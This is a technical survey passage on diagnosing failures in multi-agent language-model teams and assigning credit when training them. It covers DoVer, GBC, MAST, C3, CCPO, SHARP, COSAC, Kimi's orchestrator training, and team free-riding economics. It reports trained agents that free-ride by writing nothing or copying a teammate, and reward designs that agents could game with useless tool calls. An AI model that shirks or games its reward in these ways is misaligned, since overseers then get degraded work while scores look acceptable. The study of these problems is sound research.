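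Inserted errors can also leave marks that natural errors don't. Xu and Gao found that in 310 of the 311 text-game runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the inserted error because of how the benchmark resumed the run. Models they trained on these runs learned to look for where the reasoning ended, and scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added task-related reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

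AFTraj mixes inserted errors with natural ones, which reveals a similar problem. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier whose only input is the words of a single turn, so it can't check that turn against the rest of the run.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors | All 163 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

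The overall scores are equal only because two-thirds of the failures have inserted errors. An engineer with real failures should prefer GPT-4.1.

Natural failures can have misleading patterns too. Naagarajan and Streif studied 596 failures of a single agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each run to find an action that made the required result impossible, and found one in only 66 cases. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the failure was labelled at that point by convention. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, but close to chance on the failures where replay confirmed a decisive step. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on such a rule. An engineer can make the same comparison with a few dozen labelled failures before paying for a trained model.

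### Correcting the run and trying again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label based only on reading can't separate a cause from something that happened to accompany the failure. They want claims about causes to rest on a re-run in which only the suspected cause has changed. DoVer, the method of Ma and colleagues, does something close to this:

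1. A language model splits the failed run into attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. It names a suspected agent and step in each attempt.
3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan, or an instruction to another agent, at that point.
4. The team continues from a saved copy of the state, three times for each edit.

Ma and colleagues count a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three re-runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two re-runs but make little or no progress. The table covers web tasks from AssistantBench, general assistant questions from GAIA, and school mathematics from GSMPlus. The remaining suspicions, not included in the percentages, were partly confirmed.

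| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful re-runs | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

Asking the model to criticise and revise its final answer instead repaired none of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When.

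Many results were inconclusive because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases. Those three failures were due more to the tools than to anything an agent had written.

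Even if a run succeeds after an agent's step is edited, that step may not have caused the failure. If re-runs succeed 30% of the time without any edit, there is a 22% chance that at least two of three will succeed after a useless edit. Comparing them with an equal number of re-runs without the edit would guard against this. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 70% takes about a dozen re-runs with the edit and a dozen without. Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the original step was wrong, since a better plan may avoid another agent's mistake. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each repair the same run.

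If no single correction works, pairs of corrections should be tested next, because the run may have two independent faults. Five suspected steps make ten pairs, so it helps to read the logs to keep the list of suspected steps short. DoVer also needs saved states. The Who&When logs don't contain enough information to restart the teams, so Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also tried re-running the team to check suspected steps, and step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The gain was small partly because re-running tests whether a correction changes the result, while the labels also depend on which agent was supposed to catch the mistake.

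### Measuring influence with gradients

In *GBC*, Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026) trace influence through the language models themselves. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. GBC calculates how much the probability of a later agent's output would change if the embeddings of an earlier message changed slightly. One version of the weight is

weight(message → output) = mean over the message's tokens of ‖∂P(output) / ∂embedding‖₁,

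where ‖ ‖₁ means adding up the absolute values. For each output, GBC normally keeps only the earlier message with the largest weight, and works backwards from the final result in this way. Another language model reads the resulting chains, together with a description of what went wrong, and rewrites the agents' prompts.

Yang and colleagues tested GBC on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotels, trains and similar bookings. The rate at which a team using Qwen3-32B recorded everything the customer had asked for rose from 28.9% to 54.4%. On retail customer service tasks from τ-bench, the best versions raised the team's success rate from 13.0% to 24.3%, slightly above a single agent's 22.6%. But the results varied widely. With the formula above, a team using Llama 3.3 70B fell from 57% to 7% on MultiWOZ's measure of completed requests.

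Better results are only indirect evidence that GBC finds the right agent, because the model that rewrites the prompts is also given the correct answers to the training tasks. Yang and colleagues checked whether the chains included the agent for the right subject, such as the hotel agent in a conversation about hotels, but that agent may not be the one that made the mistake.

Influence also differs from fault. A correct plan can have a large weight because the coder should depend heavily on it, and if the planner omits the empty-list case, GBC has no tokens about it to weigh. GBC is therefore better suited to choosing which prompts to examine than to assigning blame. It also requires several passes through the models and access to their parameters, so it can't trace influence inside models available only through a company's service.

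### Failures that belong to the design

Sometimes correcting any single agent's step leaves the underlying problem in place. Suppose the software team's template gives the reviewer the plan and the program but not the original task. If the planner omits a requirement, the reviewer can't notice. Correcting the plan repairs this run, so the planner's step is the decisive error, but the reviewer will miss the next omission too. Adding the task to the reviewer's prompt might help, but using a better model as the reviewer wouldn't.

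The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures by what went wrong rather than by which agent was responsible. It has 14 types of failure and covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). Human labellers reached an agreement of 0.88 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) while developing the types, and a language model labelled the full collection. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups of types: system design issues, such as violated role specifications and missing rules for when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's message; and task verification, which covers missing or incorrect checks.

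*The Ineliminable Anchor* connects these groups to three places to add checks: the instructions for each role, the hand-overs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the MAST study concluded that better models alone would not prevent every type of failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that two changes to team design in the study improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%.

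A hand-over can also pass on errors from earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct version of the software, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. Searching only the last agent's log would miss the source of many of those failures.

MAST labels describe what happened in a run, so a common failure type isn't necessarily a common cause of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of agents using Gemini 3 Flash. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failures and 14% of successes, while repeated steps appeared in 71% of failures and 59% of successes. Repetition is therefore a poor explanation for these failures, even though it was more common than incorrect verification.

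The categories also depend on how the team is organised. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that keep private information and act for different people. In such a team, an action can fail one person while faithfully serving another, so the label has to specify whose goals count.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a sample of 50 failed runs was enough to find all six broad categories of failure and all 11 subcategories that appeared in 3,211 failures. An engineer can use such a sample to choose a change to the instructions or hand-overs, then test whether it prevents failures by running the old and new designs on the same fresh tasks.

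## Using individual credit to train a team

Rewriting a prompt changes a team in one step. Reinforcement learning instead makes many small changes to the models themselves, each based on the scores of a few runs. In its simplest form, the change to agent k's model is proportional to

∇ log π_k(a_k) × (R − b),

where a_k is what the agent wrote, π_k(a_k) is the probability that it would write this, R is the team's score and b is a baseline. The first factor is the direction of change that makes a_k more likely. A score above the baseline therefore makes the agent more likely to write something similar again, and a score below it makes this less likely.

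Under a shared reward, every agent uses the same R. This can train a team because good plans lead to more passes than bad ones. Each result also depends on how well the coder happened to do, but over many runs the changes favour good plans.

However, larger teams need more runs. Suppose K agents each add an independent, equally variable amount to the score. One agent's choices then explain only 1/K of the variation in R. The rest is noise for that agent, which is half of the variation in a team of two and 90% in a team of ten. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of a shared training signal grows in proportion to team size in this additive case, so a team of ten needs about five times as many runs as a team of two for equally precise training.

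Longer runs cause a similar problem, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information however long the run is. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, an answer to a school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, the model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on hard competition problems, and agents' runs often reach 100,000 to 500,000.

### Difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition

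Researchers who trained simulated robots and game players worked on this problem long before there were teams of language models. Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had taken a default action c_k, such as standing still:

D_k = R(a_k, a_−k) − R(c_k, a_−k).

Here a_−k stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent k did, so any action that raises D_k also raises the team's score. If the team's score is the sum of the agents' contributions, the teammates' contributions cancel and agent k gets a signal free of their noise.

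In 2001, Wolpert and Tumer also described the aristocrat utility, which replaces the default with an average over the agent's own usual actions:

U_k = R(a_k, a_−k) − Σ π_k(a′) R(a′, a_−k).

Both formulas assume that someone can score combinations of actions that never happened. This is easy in a simulator with a known scoring rule.

COMA (short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, uses a critic to predict those scores instead:

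A_k = Q(s, a) − Σ π_k(a′) Q(s, (a′, a_−k)),

where Q(s, a) is the critic's prediction for the joint action a in situation s. The sum covers every action open to agent k, which works for a game with a dozen moves. But a 100-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible versions. The critic's task also grows quickly with the team, because K agents with m actions each have m^K joint actions.

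Holding the teammates' actions fixed is also a problem when agents act in turn. The coder writes its program in response to the planner's message, so pairing that program with a different plan gives little evidence of how that plan would have turned out. The C3 method avoids this by letting the later agents respond to each alternative.

Value decomposition takes a different approach and learns a separate value for each agent's action. VDN (value decomposition networks) assumes that these values add up:

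Q_team = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_K.

Training adjusts the individual values until their sum predicts the team's score. QMIX makes a weaker assumption, that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

∂Q_team / ∂Q_k ≥ 0.

With either method, if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team gets the combination with the highest predicted score.

Neither assumption holds when the best choice for one agent depends on what another is doing at the same time. Suppose two coders each write half of a program in parallel, and the program passes only if both use the same date format, A or B. If the first coder's value for A is at least as high as for B, QMIX must rate the pair (A, B) at least as high as (B, B), even though (A, B) fails and (B, B) passes. The problem is smaller if the second coder can read the first one's code, because the value of its choice can then depend on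 what it read.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) doubt that such assumptions suit language models, because the effect of a message depends so much on context. For example, a detailed plan might help a weak coder but distract a strong one.

### Normalising a shared reward

MAGRPO is the usual shared-reward method for teams of language models. It applies group relative policy optimization to the whole team, giving every message in a run the same advantage,

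A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over several runs of the same task.

According to Chen and colleagues, *Dr. MAS* traces some of the instability of this kind of training to using one baseline for agents whose rewards have different distributions. The remedy is to give each agent its own mean and standard deviation:

A_k = (R − μ_k) / σ_k.

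Agents with the same reward can have different averages because they don't all take part in the same runs. Suppose the software team adds a repair agent that works only on drafts that failed the public tests. The team passes 70% of all its runs but only 30% of those with the repair agent. The repair agent's average result is then 0.4 below a shared baseline of 0.7, however well it works.

This adds noise to training but doesn't mislead it in the long run, because the effect of a constant offset averages out. The average squared difference from the baseline is 0.37 with the shared baseline and 0.21 with the agent's own baseline of 0.3. Per-agent normalisation removes this noise without any extra runs, but it still gives the repair agent's best and worst messages in a run the same credit.

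### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training with C3's credit produces a better team. They took the Reasoner and Actor team from their ranking test and trained it on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared C3 with MAGRPO and with MAPPO, which uses a critic to estimate the expected score before each message. All three methods got eight scored answers per problem.

Averaged over five training runs, the team trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO. The difference between C3 and MAGRPO is much too large to be chance. On two easier benchmarks, the three methods scored within about a point of each other.

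With eight answers, MAGRPO trains the Reasoner on eight plans with one result each, while C3 trains it on two plans with four results each. C3's approach reduces the noise from the Actor but covers fewer plans.

The size of the gain may depend on the set-up, which limited each message to 512 tokens. Chen and colleagues also trained one model per method with a limit of 2,048. C3 improved the average over four benchmarks by 2.26 points from the starting model, and MAPPO by 1.17. MAGRPO became unstable late in training, and its answers ran up to the length limit. A shared reward with better settings might have avoided this, so this test is weak evidence about how well a shared reward can do.

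### Removing an agent or asking for ratings

CCPO, a method by Li and colleagues, gives an agent credit for the difference it makes to be there. In their tests, a Thinker writes some reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = R(Thinker and Solver) − R(Solver alone).

The Solver can't be removed, because then there would be no answer. Its reward is a mixture of the team's score and the score the Solver gets when it works alone, with more weight on the team's score if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

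With the same optimizer, CCPO scored higher than a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across all the benchmarks, it scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. Some differences strongly favored the shared reward. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the team using Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues trained each team only once and warn against reading much into small differences.

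This formula also seems unlikely to help much, because the Solver's solo answer is a separate attempt that doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Subtracting its score therefore can't help to tell a good Thinker message from a bad one on the same problem. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the average training signal unchanged and can reduce its noise compared with having no baseline, but methods such as MAGRPO already use the group's mean as a baseline. If the team passes 70% of the time and the Solver alone passes 50%, subtracting the solo score instead raises the variance of the Thinker's signal from 0.21 to 0.46. Any gain from CCPO would therefore have to come from its later rescaling of the credit or from the Solver's mixed reward.

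SEPO, from the same paper, asks the agents themselves. Each agent rates its own contribution and the other's, and the ratings determine each agent's share w_k of the credit. The reward is

1 + 0.2 × (w_k − average w_k) if the answer is right,

−1 − 0.2 × (w_k − average w_k) if it is wrong,

where the average covers the runs on the same problem. The ratings can thus change the reward by at most 0.2, and a wrong answer always gets a negative reward. When the answer is wrong, a higher rating means a larger penalty. This makes sense if the ratings measure how much an agent influenced the answer, but not if they measure how good its work was.

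SEPO did better than a shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in six. CCPO did better in seven, worse in five and equally well in three. These results are close to what chance would produce, although Li and colleagues conclude that both methods outperform the shared reward.

### Combining three rewards in SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for teams in which a planner gives subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. Each agent's reward has three parts:

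reward = 0.9 × team result + 0.9 × individual credit + 0.1 × tool score.

SHARP calculates a worker's credit by hiding that worker's result, letting the planner answer without it, and subtracting the new score from the original. This is leave-one-out credit, because it removes one worker at a time from the full team, although the paper describes it as a Shapley value. Two workers that found the same fact would both get zero credit.

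The main comparison is with MATPO, which trains the same kind of team with a shared reward. With Qwen3-8B, SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO scored 47.00% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. SHARP's average gain over MATPO across four benchmarks was 1.75 points. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is a relative gain averaged over several baselines, including untrained teams.

Giving individual credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00%. The full gain appeared only when both the planner and the workers received it. However, the test had 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points if each question gets one attempt.

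After training with SHARP, 12.96% of the workers' contributions raised the score, 4.40% lowered it, and the remaining 83% made no difference. Individual credit is therefore zero most of the time in this system, and the shared part of the reward still provides much of the training signal.

### Estimating credit without extra scoring

Scoring a result can be expensive, for example if it requires a long test suite or a human judge. COSAC, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues, gets individual credit from runs that already have scores:

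1. Run the team several times and score each result.
2. Sort each agent's messages into groups of similar texts.
3. Use ridge regression to estimate how much each group of messages adds to the score.
4. For each message, let the later agents write several continuations, and do the same for fresh alternatives to the message.
5. Predict the scores of all these continuations with the regression, and take the difference as the message's credit.

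This is close to adjusted plus-minus, with kinds of messages in place of players. The continuations matter because a plan may mainly affect what the coder writes. The models must generate more text for them, but no further scoring is needed.

Deshmukh and colleagues trained a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer to write short Python programs, using a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each. During training, the team passed an average of 94.8% of tests with COSAC and 86.7% with a shared reward. But there were only ten programming tasks, one of which accounts for 81% of the gain, and the two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 pairs of training runs. The scores also come from the training tasks, so they measure how fast the team learned those tasks rather than how well it would do on new ones.

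In another test, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on all of them agreeing on the right answer, the average training score was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with a shared reward. When it depended on how many of them were right, the gap fell to 0.019, and the shared reward had a slightly higher final score.

The basic version of COSAC assumes that the agents' contributions add up. Deshmukh and colleagues tested it on a game that breaks this assumption, in which two agents win only if their choices match in a certain way. Regret, the reward lost during training, was 0.144 for basic COSAC and 0.104 for the shared reward, so using individual credit from a wrong model was worse than using no individual credit. Adding a regression column for each pair of choices reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084. For the programming team, Deshmukh and colleagues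 included such columns from the start.

Another problem is that training one agent makes the recorded runs less relevant to the next. The HA-GRPO method gives more weight to runs that the changed agents would still be likely to produce. These weights multiply from agent to agent, so their noise can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. COSAC instead trains the agents in the order they work. When it trains an agent, the later agents haven't changed yet, so continuations can use them as they were.

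All of these tests used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly in teams of two to four agents. The tasks were math problems, short programs, and questions with a known answer. Zhang's survey of credit assignment found 56 core methods for training language models, but only four were for multiple agents.

### Training an orchestrator

Zhang's survey of orchestration traces divides an orchestrator's decisions about other agents into five kinds: when to create a subagent, which agent to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision about when to stop.

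When a run fails, the score doesn't show whether the orchestrator delegated badly or the subagent worked badly. Suppose an orchestrator asks a search subagent for "the company's revenue" and gets a figure for the wrong year. Repeated tests might show that the subagent finds the right figure 30% of the time with this instruction and 90% of the time when the instruction includes the year. A better subagent might be right 85% of the time with the original instruction. Training either agent could fix the problem, so which one to blame depends partly on which one the engineer can change.

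SHARP sets the planner's individual credit in proportion to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. If one of four workers has a credit of 1 and the others have zero or less, the average is 0.25. A plan that used only the first worker would average 1, so the planner has an incentive to avoid useless subtasks. But a harmful subtask lowers the planner's individual credit no more than a useless one does.

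Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, handles credit assignment by training only the orchestrator. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on one of these models, describes the subagents as fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Training treats their outputs as part of the orchestrator's environment, like the contents of a web page. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this to a football team in which only the coach learns.

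Freezing the subagents makes training more stable because the orchestrator doesn't have to adapt to teammates that keep changing. But freezing them doesn't separate bad delegation from bad work in a single run. A sensible instruction still gets a low reward if the subagent happens to fail, and only averaging over many runs corrects this. The orchestrator also learns to work with these particular subagents, including their weaknesses, so some of what it learned could be less useful if they are replaced later.

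The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the quality of the final result. The other two parts address specific problems. An orchestrator may learn to do everything itself and never discover that delegating would work better, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. That alone would encourage it to create many subagents with nothing sensible to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which leaves only the quality of the result.

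Reducing these weights matters because neither extra reward measures usefulness; a subagent can complete a pointless subtask, for example. The extra rewards help the orchestrator explore early in training, and the final stage can then remove delegation that doesn't improve results, although some early habits may remain.

Moonshot also limits runs by critical steps instead of total steps:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent),

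where the sum runs over the stages of the run. If an orchestrator takes one step and starts three subagents that need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Dividing the same 60 steps equally would reduce this to 21. Adding more subagents without shortening the longest one saves nothing.

The trained swarm scored 79.0% on finding and collecting many facts, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. These results show that the whole system is useful, but not how much the three-part reward contributed, because the comparison changes both the training and the number of agents.

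*SwarmBench* (2026) gives some evidence that running more subagents at once does not necessarily save more time. Among the orchestrators tested, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The paper attributes time savings to less waiting and less repeated work.

Kimi says K2.5's swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang reports that its successor, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and treats these as the company's own figures for the system's capacity. Zhang considers K2.5's training the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, though the survey predates K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi (2026) has since introduced. Public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe how agents work in parallel but not whether the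 companies train them to coordinate.

### Successful and useful tool calls

A tool usually can't learn, so in training the credit belongs to the agent's decision to call it. The easiest thing to check is whether the call worked. SHARP's tool score is the average of such checks over an agent's calls:

tool score = (1/T) Σ validity of call j,

where T is the number of calls. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) similarly rewards an orchestrator for the share of its outputs that follow the required format, alongside rewards for accuracy, efficiency, and using several tools in parallel.

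These checks help early in training, when a model may still write calls that no tool can parse. They also give some feedback when every run fails. But a successful call isn't necessarily useful, and some calls are useful because they fail. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Tool call | Works without error | Pass rate with its result | Pass rate without its result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search returns an irrelevant page | Yes | 60% | 60% |
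| A search finds the required formula | Yes | 80% | 55% |
| A test run times out and reveals an endless loop | No | 75% | 50% |

Rewarding successful calls would give the two searches the same reward and discourage the test run. Rewarding useful calls would mean comparing the last two columns, which gives the irrelevant search nothing and each of the other calls 25 points. That comparison requires extra runs with the call's result hidden, and its outcome depends on what else the agent knows, so a second search for the same formula would add nothing.

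The formula in *Who Deserves the Reward?* averages the checks, but the pseudocode in its appendix adds them up. With a sum, an agent would get as much reward for nine valid calls as it gets from the shared part of the reward for one correct answer, so agents could learn to make calls whether or not they help.

Usefulness also depends on the answer key. In one of the paper's examples, a worker labeled harmful looked up which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and correctly reported that there were no formal parties yet. The key evidently required a party name, so the accurate report lowered the team's score. Training on this example would discourage the worker from giving that report.

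### Individual credit at equal compute

Methods for assigning individual credit differ in the computation they add. An improvement over a shared reward is less convincing if the new method used more computation, since the extra computation could have been used for more runs with the shared reward.

| Method | Scored results | Other differences from a shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| C3 with two agents | The same number | Fewer messages, 10 per problem instead of 16 |
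| CCPO | Twice as many | One more Solver message per run |
| SEPO | The same number | Ratings from both agents |
| SHARP | One more for each worker removed | About twice the training time per batch |
| COSAC, programming test | The same number | Four continuations per agent in each run |

Suppose a method for assigning individual credit doubles the compute needed for training. With the same compute, training on a shared reward could use twice as many runs, which would halve the variance of its signal. If the agents' contributions are equal and add up, perfect individual credit would divide the variance by the number of agents, K. The two options are then equally good for a team of two, and individual credit is better for larger teams. Real estimates of credit contain errors, so the team has to be larger still to justify the extra compute.

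Deshmukh and colleagues tested something close to this in a simulated game where each agent chooses one of four actions. Each method could score the same number of results. The table shows each method's regret.

| Agents | Shared reward | COSAC | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.255 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.263 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.273 |

The shared reward was best for two agents, about equal to COSAC for four, and worse than COSAC for larger teams. C3 performed worst at every team size, even though its credit was much more accurate than the shared reward. With 16 agents, its average squared error was roughly 15 times smaller. But C3 used many of its scored results to measure credit, which left fewer for improving the agents.

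The two studies used C3 differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the large gain that Chen and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues had only two agents and could use each final answer to compare both plans and solutions, so C3 needed no extra scoring. Deshmukh and colleagues' version needs separate continuations. Sharing results also becomes harder in a longer chain, because trying two alternatives at every step would take 1,024 runs for ten agents.

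For language models, the evidence that individual credit is better at equal compute comes mostly from the MATH500 result. That result shows a large gain across five training runs, but it covers only one small model, two agents and short answers. The results for CCPO and SHARP don't settle the question because both methods used more computation than training with the shared reward. The COSAC comparison used equal numbers of scored results, but its tests with language models were very small.

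A fairer test would give each method the same total computation, choose its learning rate and number of runs per task separately, and repeat the training several times, measuring results on new tasks. The learning rate can greatly affect the results. In the programming test, COSAC used four times its default rate to make up for its smaller advantages, and neither method was tuned for those tasks. In the SHARP comparison, the shared-reward team could have had about 16 runs per question instead of eight in the same training time.

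A shared reward with a separate baseline for each agent is the best method to try first when training a team of two or three agents. Individual credit is more promising for larger teams, especially if it can reuse results that have already been scored.

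## Free-riding under a shared reward

Under a shared reward, an idle agent receives as much as the one that solved the task. Economists explained long ago why this can ruin a team of people, but only part of their argument applies to AI agents.

### The economic argument

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, described two men lifting cargo into a truck together. No one can tell from the amount loaded how hard each man lifted, so a man who slacks bears only part of the resulting loss. Their solution was a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason not to slack either.

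Suppose four workers produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts and share it equally, and an effort of e costs a worker e²/2. Each worker then chooses e to maximise

(e + the others' efforts) / 4 − e²/2,

which gives e = 1/4, because a worker receives only a quarter of any extra output. The team as a whole would do best with e = 1.

| | Effort per worker | Output | Total cost of effort | Net surplus |
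|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Best for the team | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Hiring more workers doesn't increase output. With n workers, each supplies 1/n and the total is still 1.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that teams can't eliminate free-riding by using unequal shares or a more complex formula to divide their output. If pay depends only on total output and always adds up to exactly that output, then when everyone puts in the efficient amount of effort, at least one worker would gain by doing less, so those efforts are never an equilibrium.

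*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a full proof. For the intuition, suppose all four workers supply an effort of 1 and one of them cuts back to 0.9. Output falls by 0.1, and the worker saves effort worth 0.095. Nobody knows who slacked, so deterring all four means cutting everyone's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.38 in total. But output fell by only 0.1, so a rule that shares out exactly the output can't cut total pay by more than that.

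An outsider who keeps whatever output isn't paid to the workers can solve the free-riding problem. In one of Border's schemes, each worker gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise. With a bonus of 0.75 and a target of 4, each of four workers is 0.25 better off supplying full effort than doing nothing if the other three also supply full effort, and the outsider keeps 1. But it is also an equilibrium for all four to do nothing, because no worker can profitably reach the target alone. The outsider could also profit by secretly paying one worker to make the team just miss the target, since the outsider would then keep almost 4.

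Holmstrom's result has limits. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that if workers dislike risk, a contract that pays out exactly the team's output can sometimes prevent free-riding. Its "massacre" contract punishes all but one worker when output is low. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that measuring output in more than one way can also help. For four workers who each choose a single level of effort, two measures are generally enough, provided they respond differently to different workers' efforts.

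### What changes in training

A firm has to divide its money among its workers, but a designer can give all four agents the full team reward. Each agent in the example would then maximise total output minus its own cost, and would choose an effort of 1. Holmstrom's theorem doesn't apply because there is no fixed sum to share out.

Unlike a person, a language model doesn't tire from writing a longer review, and the extra length doesn't lower its reward in training unless the reward includes a penalty for tokens or length. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) treats tokens and calls to outside services as effort, and argues that teams of language models face a problem with the same structure as that of human teams. This is true only if each agent is penalized for its own tokens and receives just part of the benefit.

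Suppose a careful review raises the software team's pass rate by 5 percentage points, but a length penalty reduces the reviewer's own reward by 0.02. If the three agents split the team reward, the reviewer gains only 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017 from the review and does better by skipping it. If each agent gets the full reward, the reviewer gains 0.05 and the review is worthwhile. If the penalty were 0.06, the reviewer would do better by skipping the review even with the full reward. Skipping would be the right decision if the extra tokens are worth 0.06; otherwise, the penalty is badly set.

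A reviewer can also stop contributing when effort carries no penalty, because the effect of its work may go undetected in training. Suppose it receives the full reward and is careful in 50 runs and careless in another 50. The careless reviews will have the higher pass rate about 27% of the time by chance. An agent with even less influence on the score gets almost no useful signal, so chance or a slight bias elsewhere in training can determine its habits.

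These two causes need different remedies. If a reviewer loses more reward through the length penalty than its work earns, the designer can lower the penalty, or penalize every agent for the whole team's tokens so that no agent gains by leaving work to a teammate. More accurate credit won't fix this problem. If the score barely responds to what an agent does, more runs or a difference reward can help the agent learn, but removing the length penalty won't.

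### Evidence of lazy agents

Researchers saw free-riding in game-playing agents before there were teams of language models. The 2018 paper that introduced value decomposition networks describes a "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned to play well, a second agent's exploration mostly interferes with the first and lowers the team's score, so the second agent learns to do little.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found something similar in ReMA, a system for mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other does the reasoning. They take turns and share an underlying model and a reward. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing, or just summarised or copied the planner's message.

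Zhang and colleagues measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. An instruction not to give trivial responses narrowed the gap in influence and raised the score on MATH500 from 74.4% to 75.6%, but the untrained team had scored 75.0%.

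Zhang and colleagues attribute free-riding to the training formula, which divides each run's signal by its number of turns. A successful run with an advantage of 1 gives each turn 0.5 if it has two turns and 0.25 if it has four. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so their successes received more reinforcement per turn.

This explanation is incomplete. The paper says that short runs are also penalised less when they fail, but its formula penalises them more, at −0.5 per turn compared with −0.25 for long runs. If short and long runs succeed equally often and the baseline is the average score, the larger rewards and penalties for short runs cancel out on average. The division could still favour laziness if lazy runs tend to succeed quickly and fail slowly, for example because the planner solves easy problems without help.

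The proposed fix, Dr. MAMR, removes the division. It also rewards messages for influencing the next one, with that influence averaged over similar messages from other runs, and trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and restart when that would help. The table shows average percentage scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| System | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
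|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

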